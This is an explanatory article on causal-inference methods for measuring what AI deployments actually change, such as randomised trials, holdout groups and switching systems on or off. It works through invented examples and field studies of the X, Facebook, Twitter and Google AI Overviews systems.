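# Estimating the causal effect of an AI deployment on real-world outcomes

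## What the effect of a deployment means, and why benchmarks do not show it

The causal effect of an AI deployment is the difference between what happened after an organisation started using an AI system and what would have happened without it. A hospital that gives its radiologists an AI tool for reading scans can count the cancers they find afterwards, but not the cancers they would have found in the same weeks without the tool. Statisticians call this unobserved outcome the counterfactual, and most of the work of estimating an effect goes into finding a credible substitute for it.

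The methods are older than modern AI and come from farm and medical trials, labour economics and, more recently, product testing at internet companies. Researchers apply them to AI systems to learn whether a system delivers the benefit its makers expect, and to find harm that tests of the system on its own did not reveal.

### Two potential outcomes

For an outcome Y, such as a patient's survival or the number of complaints a support worker resolves in a day, each person i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1) with the AI system and Y_i(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), which nobody can observe because each person either has the system or does not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so the school cannot observe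 what her test score would have been after the standard one.

Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Y(0) therefore needs as clear a description as Y(1), because "without the AI" might mean older software, a human adviser or nothing at all.

Comparing the same person before and after a treatment does not solve the problem. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone whose headache goes away after taking an aspirin. The headache might have gone away anyway. Statistically, the person before the pill and the person after it are two different units, each with one outcome missing. A company makes the same mistake when it compares this quarter's figures with those from before its AI launch, unless nothing else changed in between.

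Holland's statistical way out is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over a population:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average over everyone in the population. A close relative is the average effect on the treated, meaning the people who actually had the system. With Z = 1 for those people and Z = 0 for the rest, it is:

average effect on the treated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]

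The effect on the people treated and the average effect on everyone can have opposite signs. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that would make them worse off on average if they all received it, with an effect of about −0.5. An imaginary perfect doctor, who knows each patient's effect in advance, treats only those it will not hurt. The treated patients gain, and on average they end up 2.17 ahead of the untreated. Something similar can happen with AI tools if the people who keep using them are the ones they suit. An estimate for current users is then a poor guide to the effect of making the tool compulsory.

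Using this notation also means assuming that a person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system, and that "the system" is a single well-defined thing. Statisticians call a violation of the first assumption interference. The second assumption is awkward for products whose makers replace the underlying model every few months.

### Why users and non-users differ

Suppose a company offers an AI writing assistant to 1,000 support agents and lets each of them decide whether to use it. The assistant changes nobody's output. Half the agents are experienced and resolve 30 complaints a day, and the other half are new and resolve 20. The experienced agents are more eager to use new software.

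| | Users | Non-users | Complaints resolved per day, with or without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced agents | 400 | 100 | 30 |
| New agents | 100 | 400 | 20 |
| Group average per day | 28 | 22 | |

A manager who compares users with non-users sees a gain of 6 complaints a day, or 27%, from a tool that does nothing. The algebra behind the error is general:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + {E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]}

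The left side is the raw gap between users and non-users. The first term on the right is the effect on the users. The term in braces is the selection bias, the gap the two groups would have had if nobody had used the tool. In the example, the effect is 0 and the selection bias is 6.

The same bias can hide harm. If the assistant slowed every user by 2 complaints a day, the users would average 26, still 4 more than the non-users (−2 + 6 = 4), and the manager would mistake a harmful product for a successful one.

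This bias is called confounding. It arises when the people who adopt a system differ from those who do not in ways that also affect the outcome. Ding works through a well-known medical case that shows how misleading confounding can be. Across 700 kidney-stone patients, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive puncture procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). Surgery looked worse overall because surgeons had tended to operate on the large stones, which are harder to treat by either method.

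Comparing workers with the same experience also corrects the estimate in the invented example, since experienced users and experienced non-users both resolve 30 complaints. But it works there only because experience is the sole difference between the groups and the company has a record of it. Real adopters may also be more motivated, or have easier cases or a more helpful boss, and often nobody has recorded these differences.

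### What random assignment does

If the company instead chose the 500 users by lottery, each group would have, on average, 250 experienced and 250 new agents. Both groups would then average 25 resolved complaints a day, and the difference would average zero, which is the tool's true effect. If the tool slowed agents by 2 complaints a day, the difference would average −2.

A lottery makes Z independent of both potential outcomes, so E[Y(0) | Z = 1] equals E[Y(0) | Z = 0] and the selection bias is zero. The treated are also a random sample of everyone, so the effect on the treated equals the average effect, and the difference in means estimates both. The lottery removes bias from unrecorded differences as well as recorded ones, which adjusting for known characteristics cannot guarantee.

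"Unbiased" means right on average over all the lotteries the company might have run. The estimate from any single draw will be a little off. If 260 experienced agents land in the treatment group and 240 in the control group, the averages are 25.2 and 24.8, a difference of 0.4 even though the tool has no effect. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one draw to the next. For a difference in means it is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s² is the variance of the outcome within a group and n is the group's size. Here it is about 0.32. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.2 to 1.0. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

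One practical problem with lotteries is that some people who win access will ignore the tool, so comparing winners with losers gives the effect of being offered the tool, known as the intention-to-treat effect, rather than the effect of using it.

### What an offline evaluation leaves out

An offline evaluation tests a model's outputs on fixed tasks or prompts, and a benchmark is a standardised test of this kind. These tests measure the quality of the outputs, such as how many exam questions the model answers correctly or how often its reading of a scan matches an expert's. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) contrast offline evaluations with trials that randomise people to have AI access or not and then measure their behaviour, performance or wellbeing.

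A good output leads to a good outcome only if people use the system and do something different because of it. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) treats use and behaviour change as separate levels of evaluation, because people may use a system heavily without changing what they do. Students, for example, can spend hours in a tutoring app without learning much. The outcome also depends on what the system replaces. A chatbot that gives decent medical advice is better than no advice but may be worse than a nurse. The system may also create work for other people, as when a tool speeds up one team but leaves the next with more errors to fix. Effects also change over time, as users learn when to trust the system or as they stop checking it.

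A hypothetical example shows how much these links can matter. A diagnostic model is right in 92% of test cases, and the doctors who will use it are right in 85%, so the model is 7 percentage points more accurate offline. The doctors consult the model in half their cases and adopt its answer in 40% of those, or a fifth of all cases. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy rises to 86.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. But suppose having the model makes the doctors slightly less careful, and their own accuracy falls to 83% in the other four-fifths of cases. Overall accuracy is then 84.8%, slightly lower than before the hospital bought the model, although the model's benchmark score is still 92%.

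Recent work gives good reason to doubt that a benchmark can stand in for a field study, though it does not establish how often the two disagree. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes how systems in several fields repeatedly achieve strong benchmark results but have unreliable practical value. It attributes part of the gap to "proxy displacement", which means treating an easily scored metric as a valid measure of something more complex. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) focuses more on users. It argues that many effects arise from how people adapt to AI, misuse it or rely on it too much, and that capability tests mostly overlook these effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and infers that some harms appear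 only in deployment.

Offline tests are still needed, because they are quick and can catch a dangerous fault before anyone is exposed to it. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) calls them crucial evidence that a system is safe and effective, but treats measuring impact as a separate task that needs other data. Usage logs don't measure impact either. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), from a research network that specialises in randomised studies of anti-poverty programmes, warns that engagement and technical performance data alone cannot show whether learning, health or income improved.

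A harmful side effect is an unintended worsening of some outcome, for users or third parties, relative to what would have happened without the system. A bad event after a launch is not necessarily a side effect, since it might have happened anyway. A side effect can also go unnoticed, even in a perfectly randomised study, if nobody measured the outcome or if the harm falls on a few people and disappears in the average. For example, if a tool raises the outcome by one point for nine users in ten and lowers it by five points for the tenth, the average effect is still positive, at 0.4 points.

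### The growth of field studies

Randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of AI are becoming more common. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) counts entries in two registries where economists announce trials before or while they run them. Of 10,214 trials registered between 2019 and mid-2026, 739 involved AI. AI trials are on course to make up one in five registrations, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The count relies on keywords such as "machine learning" and "chatbot", so it may include some trials in which AI plays a minor part.

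In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used language models to sort the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of clinical trials, and found 8,532 AI-related studies by the end of April 2026. Of these, 78% began in 2020 or later, but only 30.5% are randomised. When the same studies are sorted by stage of evaluation, 38% are retrospective validation, which means testing a model on existing data, and 21% are silent evaluation, in which the model runs alongside care without influencing it. So roughly three in five of the studies are closer to offline evaluations and cannot show what a deployment does to patients.

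Many more trials have also been registered than have reported results. J-PAL still described completed studies as scarce in February 2026. The economists' AI trials are planned to last 11.3 months on average, and the Center for Global Development estimates that the leading laboratories go through more than three generations of models in that time. Many of the estimates will therefore be for systems that their users have already replaced.

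Researchers can estimate the missing counterfactual in several ways. The UK Government guidance recommends considering random assignment first, because whoever runs a digital service can usually control who has access and when. Internet companies routinely run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users. A holdout group is a random share of users who go without a feature that everyone else has. Where colleagues share patients or work, researchers can randomly assign whole clinics or teams (cluster randomisation) or randomise the order in which sites receive the system. Economists run field experiments in workplaces and markets, using a lottery to decide which workers or firms get an AI tool.

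Without random assignment, analysts can compare users with non-users who have similar recorded characteristics. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in outcomes over time in a group without the AI from the change in the group with it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of places or firms without the AI, with weights chosen so that its past outcomes match those of the place or firm that adopted it. Bans and outages provide natural experiments because they take an AI system away from people who did not choose to give it up.

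## Deciding what to remove and what to compare it with

The same deployment can appear beneficial or harmful depending on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a health insurer gives its members a chatbot that advises them whether to treat a problem at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. The table gives invented results for the new chatbot and five alternatives. A missed emergency occurs when a member who needs urgent care stays at home.

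| What members use | Choose the right care (%) | Effect of the new chatbot (points) | Missed emergencies per 1,000 | Effect of the new chatbot (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chatbot | 78 | | 12 | |
| No help | 60 | +18 | 20 | −8 |
| Web search | 68 | +10 | 15 | −3 |
| Previous model | 75 | +3 | 9 | +3 |
| Rival chatbot | 79 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Nurse phone line | 86 | −8 | 5 | +7 |

All five effects are correct, but they are answers to different questions. An insurer that wants to close its nurse line needs the effect in the last row. An insurer deciding whether to upgrade needs the comparison with the previous model, where the new chatbot gives better advice overall but causes three more missed emergencies per 1,000. A study that compared the new chatbot only with no help would find fewer missed emergencies and would not detect the increase caused by the upgrade.

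The realistic alternative is often a mixture of options. If half the members would otherwise get no help, 30% would search the web and 20% would call a nurse, then 67.6% would choose the right care without the chatbot (0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 68 + 0.2 × 86). The chatbot's effect is then 10.4 points, assuming that each option works equally well for whoever picks it.

Companies often test each new version only against the last one, which can hide a harm that builds up slowly. If five upgrades each add 0.6 missed emergencies per 1,000, the total increase is three per 1,000, but each step may be too small to notice. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a researcher's description of a similar "boiling frog" problem, in which a large overall change can look like a series of small ones because the reference point keeps moving.

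Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. The interviewees described control groups with only basic internet search, with other software, or with access to human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. The interviewees wanted researchers to state which tool or way of working the AI displaces and, where possible, to agree on standard control conditions for common settings. The sample is small and includes only one person from an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence of the problems researchers meet than of how common those problems are.

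In their guidelines for trials, Kelly and colleagues likewise want researchers to justify the control condition and name the comparison in the study's title. They also warn against giving the treatment group other advantages along with the AI, such as training or a better interface, because the trial then estimates their combined effect. One remedy is to give the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. A control condition without any AI is getting harder to arrange, since participants can open another chatbot and some developers refuse to work without AI.

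### Switching on and switching off

People who have just lost an AI system differ from people who never had it, because they may have changed their habits, lost skills or built their work around it. Let Y(a, b) be the outcome for a person whose AI was in state a before the study and is in state b during it. The four possibilities are Y(on, on), Y(on, off), Y(off, off) and Y(off, on), and each design compares a different pair.

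| Design | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Give the system to a random half of people who have not had it | Y(off, on) − Y(off, off) |
| Take the system away from a random half of existing users | Y(on, off) − Y(on, on) |
| Keep a random group without the system from launch onwards | Y(on, on) − Y(off, off), once the others have had it for a while |

Outages and bans belong in the second row. The third row comes closest to the question people usually have in mind, which is how different things are because the system exists. It splits into two parts:

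Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = [Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)] + [Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)]

The first bracket is what users lose when the system is removed. The second is the lasting effect of past use on them, which an experiment that only removes the system cannot detect.

In another invented example, radiologists find 80% of cancers before their hospital buys an AI tool. Two years later they find 88% with the tool but only 74% without it, because they have lost practice. Removing the tool lowers detection by 14 percentage points, but the real gain from the original 80% is only 8 points. The other 6 points are the radiologists' loss of skill, which is wrongly included in the tool's benefit when that benefit is estimated from a removal experiment. Kelly and colleagues note that some harms from AI may appear only after long use or once the tool has gone.

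Lasting effects can also make a system look harmless. If an AI system changes people's opinions and the change persists after they stop using it, then Y(on, off) equals Y(on, on), so a removal experiment will measure no effect, however large the original change was.

### The experiment on X's feed algorithm

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between feeds in both directions in one experiment. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The default algorithmic feed selected and ordered posts for each user and added some from accounts the user did not follow. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first.

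The researchers worked independently of X and recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. During the first survey, they randomly assigned each person to the chronological or algorithmic feed and offered to pay them for staying on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second. Of these, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and random assignment moved 580 of them to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and 1,841 of them moved to the chronological feed.

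The analysis estimated both switches with one equation:

Y = α + β₁(started off × assigned on) + β₂(started on × assigned off) + β₃(started on) + controls + error

Here "on" means the algorithmic feed. β₁ estimates Y(off, on) − Y(off, off) for people who started without the algorithm, and β₂ estimates Y(on, off) − Y(on, on) for people who started with it. Random assignment prevents selection bias in both estimates, but not in β₃, which compares people who had chosen different feeds before the study began.

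The main results are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
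| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist account | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

None of the changes from switching off was statistically significant. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

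Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If prior exposure to the algorithm made no difference, switching it off should have moved the index about 0.12 the other way. The estimate was 0.02, and its reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A lack of data does not explain the missing effect, because the group that started with the algorithm on was three times as large as the group that started with it off.

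These are intention-to-treat effects, since some people did not stay on their assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they had complied always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, 89% were on their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues report very similar results when they estimate the effect on people who complied.

The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The extension saved the first 100 posts each person would see on either feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear on the algorithmic feed, posts from political activists were 27% more likely, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5)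 even in their chronological feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm kept the accounts they had followed while using it, so some of the ranking's effects remained after it was switched off.

The experiment gives good evidence that the two switches had different effects on the people who made them, but weaker evidence of why. Users had chosen their own starting feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The algorithm was also the default, so many people who started on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before.

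The individual attitude results are also less certain than the overall pattern. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new causal claims. P is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The combined index just meets this threshold, at P = 0.004, but the separate results on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine do not.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

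The best-known earlier experiments only switched an algorithm off. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved random groups of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that posts from untrustworthy sources, which averaged 2.6% of Facebook feeds, increased by 68.8%, while uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%. However, political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

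In the notation above, the experiments estimated Y(on, off) − Y(on, on) for people who had used the algorithm for years. When the results came out, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked internal documents, objected to the timing. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill even a chronological feed with problematic content (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The X experiment partly supports her objection, because it also found no effect from switching an algorithm off but did find lasting changes in whom people followed.

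The X experiment shows that a null result from removing an algorithm cannot establish whether the algorithm had an earlier effect. It does not show that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's politics, because X is a different platform and its experiment took place three years later, under an owner with his own preferences. The X experiment also found no effect in either direction on party support or affective polarisation. The same caution about null results applies to a newer study from the Meta collaboration, in which removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs (described in University of Technology Sydney, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026).

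A chronological feed is also only one possible alternative. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) compared X's ordinary feed with a version in which a language model re-ranked posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The re-ranking changed affective polarisation, whereas the comparisons with a chronological feed had shown no change.

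### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a separate criticism of the 2020 Facebook study, that its control group had one algorithm at the start and a stricter one later. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and around the election Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its systems that were meant to make unreliable news less visible. The published paper did not report these changes.

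Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues tracked views of more than a thousand news sources in the year around the experiment. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, or equivalently 68.8% higher on the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of this gap.

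The algorithmic feed had 59% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a gap of 41%. If the changes had cut that content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the study, and had not affected the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have had about 78% as much (0.59 / 0.76), a gap of 22%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the stricter period covered only about 7 of the study's 13 weeks. The calculation is also rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge.

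The original researchers replied that their results had always been compared with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not extend them to other periods. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stood by their overall conclusions and pointed to their paper's warning that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, agreed that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

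The emergency changes did not undo the random assignment, so the estimate is still valid for those users in those three months. But readers who want to know about Facebook's normal algorithm get a comparison with a partly unusual one. If the normal algorithm was more polarising than the emergency version, a comparison that mostly used the emergency version could have missed the normal algorithm's effect on attitudes.

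### When the system changes during the study

Developers frequently change AI products, often without announcing it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse more requests. The developer had updated it under the same name, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or connected tools can have similar effects.

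How much an update during the study undermines the estimate depends on who receives it. If only some participants have the new version, they are not all receiving the same treatment, and differences between them may reflect which version they have. If everyone in the treatment group switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group remains valid, but the study estimates the average effect of a changing product, which can be misleading. Suppose support agents with an assistant handle 4 more complaints a day than the control group for five weeks, then 2 fewer a day for the seven weeks after an update. The average effect over the twelve weeks is +0.5 complaints a day ((5 × 4 − 7 × 2) / 12), so a company that looked only at the average would keep an assistant that now lowers output.

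Separate estimates for the weeks before and after the update would reveal the problem, as long as the control group is still in place. They would not prove that the update caused it, since users might have become tired of the tool or careless with it. To isolate the update's effect, the company would have to give the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups at the same time.

Alternatively, the developer can pin the version, keeping one model and its settings fixed until the study ends. Kelly and colleagues recommend this, and the researchers in the interviews wanted developers to guarantee it and to label every version clearly. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret and repeat, but ordinary users may have moved to another version by the time the results appear. A regulator deciding whether to approve a particular model needs a study of a pinned version, while a hospital buying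 a subscription might learn more from a study of the product as it changes. Outside researchers often can't pin the version. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their experiment without their knowledge.

A trial's result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because users and alternatives change. One of the interviewed researchers expected complete novices to gain little from a chatbot at first, but to do much better on the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another said that safety studies often fail to distinguish what people can do with a model today from what they could do after years of practice. A trial that finds no dangerous ability in newcomers is therefore weak evidence about the risk once the model has been available for a few years.

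Better alternatives shrink the measured benefit. In the insurer's example, members chose the right care 10.4 percentage points more often with the chatbot than they would have without it. If half of them later start using the rival chatbot, and the rest keep the same mixture of alternatives as before, 73.3% would choose the right care without the insurer's chatbot. The benefit of the insurer's chatbot then falls to 4.7 points, although the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

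There is no fixed period after which a result stops applying. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to say which model versions, users and settings their findings cover, and to treat a new version as uncertain until someone tests it. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but a field study needs new participants each time unless the organisation has kept a comparison group.

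## Keeping a random group of users without the AI

A company that sets up a holdout group when it launches an AI system can keep the group for as long as it likes, which lets it measure the system's effect years later as well as in the first weeks.

### How a holdout works

The company first assigns each user at random to a group, where they stay on every visit. The usual method combines the user's account number with a code name for the experiment and puts the result through a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same text. If the company converts that number to a whole number from 0 to 99 and withholds the AI from users who get 0 or 1, about 2% of users go without it. Using a new code name for the next experiment reshuffles everyone, so the same people don't go without it each time. Assigning accounts works better than assigning devices,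 because someone without the AI on their laptop might otherwise have it on their phone.

The next decision is how many people to hold back. With N users, a holdout share h and a standard deviation s in both groups, the earlier formula for the standard error becomes:

s × √(1/(hN) + 1/((1 − h)N))

For a million users and s = 1, the standard error is 0.002 with an even split, 0.0046 with a 5% holdout and 0.01 with a 1% holdout. The standard error is five times as large with the 1% holdout as with the even split, but 10,000 people go without the AI instead of 500,000. Platforms with hundreds of millions of users can usually accept that loss of precision.

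The holdout has to last long enough for the outcome to occur. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They said that experiments typically last from three days to three months. An experiment of that length can count clicks, but it often ends too soon to show whether people lose a skill.

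Before comparing outcomes, analysts check that the group sizes match the plan. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes an experiment on the search feature of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with a planned 50/50 split. The treatment group had 667,206 users and the control group 665,830, while an even split would put 666,518 in each. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the two groups, is 1.42. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. If WeChat had lost the records of just 1% of the treatment group, the statistic would have been about 21, which chance would produce less than once in 200,000 experiments. Such a gap matters because users rarely go missing at random. For example, if a new AI feature crashes some people's phones, the missing users may be the ones it harmed.

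The analyst then estimates the intention-to-treat effect. The standard error has to reflect that the company randomised people, not clicks or searches, because a thousand searches by one person contain much less information than one search by each of a thousand people.

### Launch tests and longer holdouts

Companies use three designs that are easy to confuse:

| Design | Who goes without what | What the comparison estimates |
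|---|---|---|
| Launch A/B test | A random group goes without one new feature, usually for days or weeks | The feature's effect soon after launch |
| Long-term holdout | A small random group goes without one feature for months or years | The feature's effect once users have adapted |
| Cumulative holdout | A small random group goes without every feature launched over a long period | The combined effect of all the features |

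*Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes long-running groups that never receive new features as common in online experiments. Such a group can reveal a harm that builds up over many small launches, but it can't show which launch caused it. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the treatment in such a cumulative holdout keeps changing, and list separating the effects of each change as an unsolved problem. A company therefore needs both the short tests and the holdout.

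Testing each new version against the last cannot detect an effect that all the versions share, and it also misses harms that build up slowly. OpenAI ran this kind of A/B test on the sycophantic ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025. Suppose pupils average 70 on an exam without a homework chatbot. Using any version lowers their scores by 5 points because they practise less, but better explanations add 1 point in the first version and one more in each of the next three. The average scores are then 66, 67, 68 and 69. Each test shows a 1-point gain over the previous version, but pupils score lower with every version than with no chatbot.

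If the score with version k is 70 + c + q_k, where c is the effect that all versions share, a test of version k against the previous one estimates q_k − q_(k−1), because c cancels out. Comparing pupils who have the chatbot with a group who don't would estimate c, but once the company gives that group the chatbot too, later tests between versions cannot recover c. Adding the original launch estimate to all the later gains does not solve this problem, because that estimate comes from pupils who had only just started using the chatbot.

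### Effects that change as users adapt

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on Microsoft's experiments, describes two ways users' responses change over time. With a novelty effect, people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest. With a primacy effect, the response grows as people get used to the change. Sigerson and colleagues cite a novelty effect at Pinterest, where notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

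Google's search advertising team studied such learning more than a decade ago. Showing more ads earns more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which the team called ad blindness. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured it by showing two random groups different ads for weeks, then showing both groups the same ads. Any difference in how often the groups clicked in this final stage had to come from what they had learned earlier. In the notation of the previous section, that difference estimates Y(on, off) − Y(off, off). The team found that people clicked less after seeing low-quality ads and more after seeing good ones. Google used the results to justify halving the number of ads in its mobile search.

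The learned effects grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. On such a curve, the share of the final effect present after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/H), where H is the number of days the effect takes to reach half its final size. Participants in the workshop put H at around a month for the effect of social media ranking changes on the number of daily users. With that value of H, a test would show 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

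A short test can also show an effect in the wrong direction. Facebook withheld some of its protections against low-quality content, including ranking penalties for clickbait, from a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, and they saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A company that relied on the one-month result might have removed the protections for everyone.

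Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare. In a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, the two-week decision matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. But this evidence mostly concerns engagement and business results. Sigerson and colleagues also note that companies tend to stop obviously bad treatments early, so there is less long-run evidence about negative effects than positive ones. It would be unwise to infer that harm to users' skills or wellbeing also shows up within two weeks.

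Another advantage of Twitter's holdout was that researchers could use it to answer a question years after the launch. When Twitter began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a chronological timeline. Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to study tweets by elected politicians in 2020. They compared how many people saw the tweets in the holdout and in a random sample of users with the ranked timeline. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. The study measured reach, not whether anyone changed their mind. It also didn't show what Twitter would have been like without ranking, since the holdout users still saw posts that other people had found and shared through the algorithm.

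### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders can sometimes create a holdout themselves. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear on some search results pages, usually above the links, and publishers say they take away visitors. The economist Saharsh Agarwal told Seufert in the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google must have tested this internally, but that he and his colleague Ananya Sen had no access to the platform. They built a Chrome extension instead.

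Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe the design. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and admitted only people who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked that each person had browsed regularly over the previous 20 days. It then randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026:

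- 396 people saw Google's ordinary results, including any summaries.
- 374 people had the summaries hidden, and the extension moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

The planned shares were 36%, 36% and 28%, and the actual group sizes fit them (chi-squared = 0.68, P = 0.71).

In the second group, the extension still recorded when Google would have shown a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. They used searches that triggered no summary as a placebo check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so a clear difference there would have suggested that the groups were not comparable or that the extension had some other effect.

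| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered a summary: clicks to other websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that triggered a summary: no click to another website | 73% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: no click to another website | 50% | 47% |

The first two rows come from the June 2026 revision, as reported by PPC Land, and the last two from the April draft. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% fall in clicks, compared with 38% in the draft, and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. The small differences in the placebo rows were not statistically significant.

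At the end of the two weeks, the groups with and without summaries were equally satisfied with Google, at about 4 on a five-point scale. They also rated the quality of the information and the ease of finding it similarly. Neither clicks on ads nor the number of searches measurably changed, but the estimate for searches is imprecise. People with the summaries hidden averaged 5 fewer searches than the control group's 98, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more.

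These results would have reassured a company that judged the summaries by user satisfaction, ad clicks and the number of searches. The harm fell on publishers, who were not among the users studied or surveyed, and it was visible only because Agarwal and Sen counted visits to other websites. Radsch (2026), who discussed their paper at a seminar, notes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that links inside the summaries supplied only about 7% of the outbound clicks on the affected searches.

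Google has argued that the remaining clicks are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to the results. Their data did not include purchases, so visitors who had read a summary may still have been more valuable to some shops.

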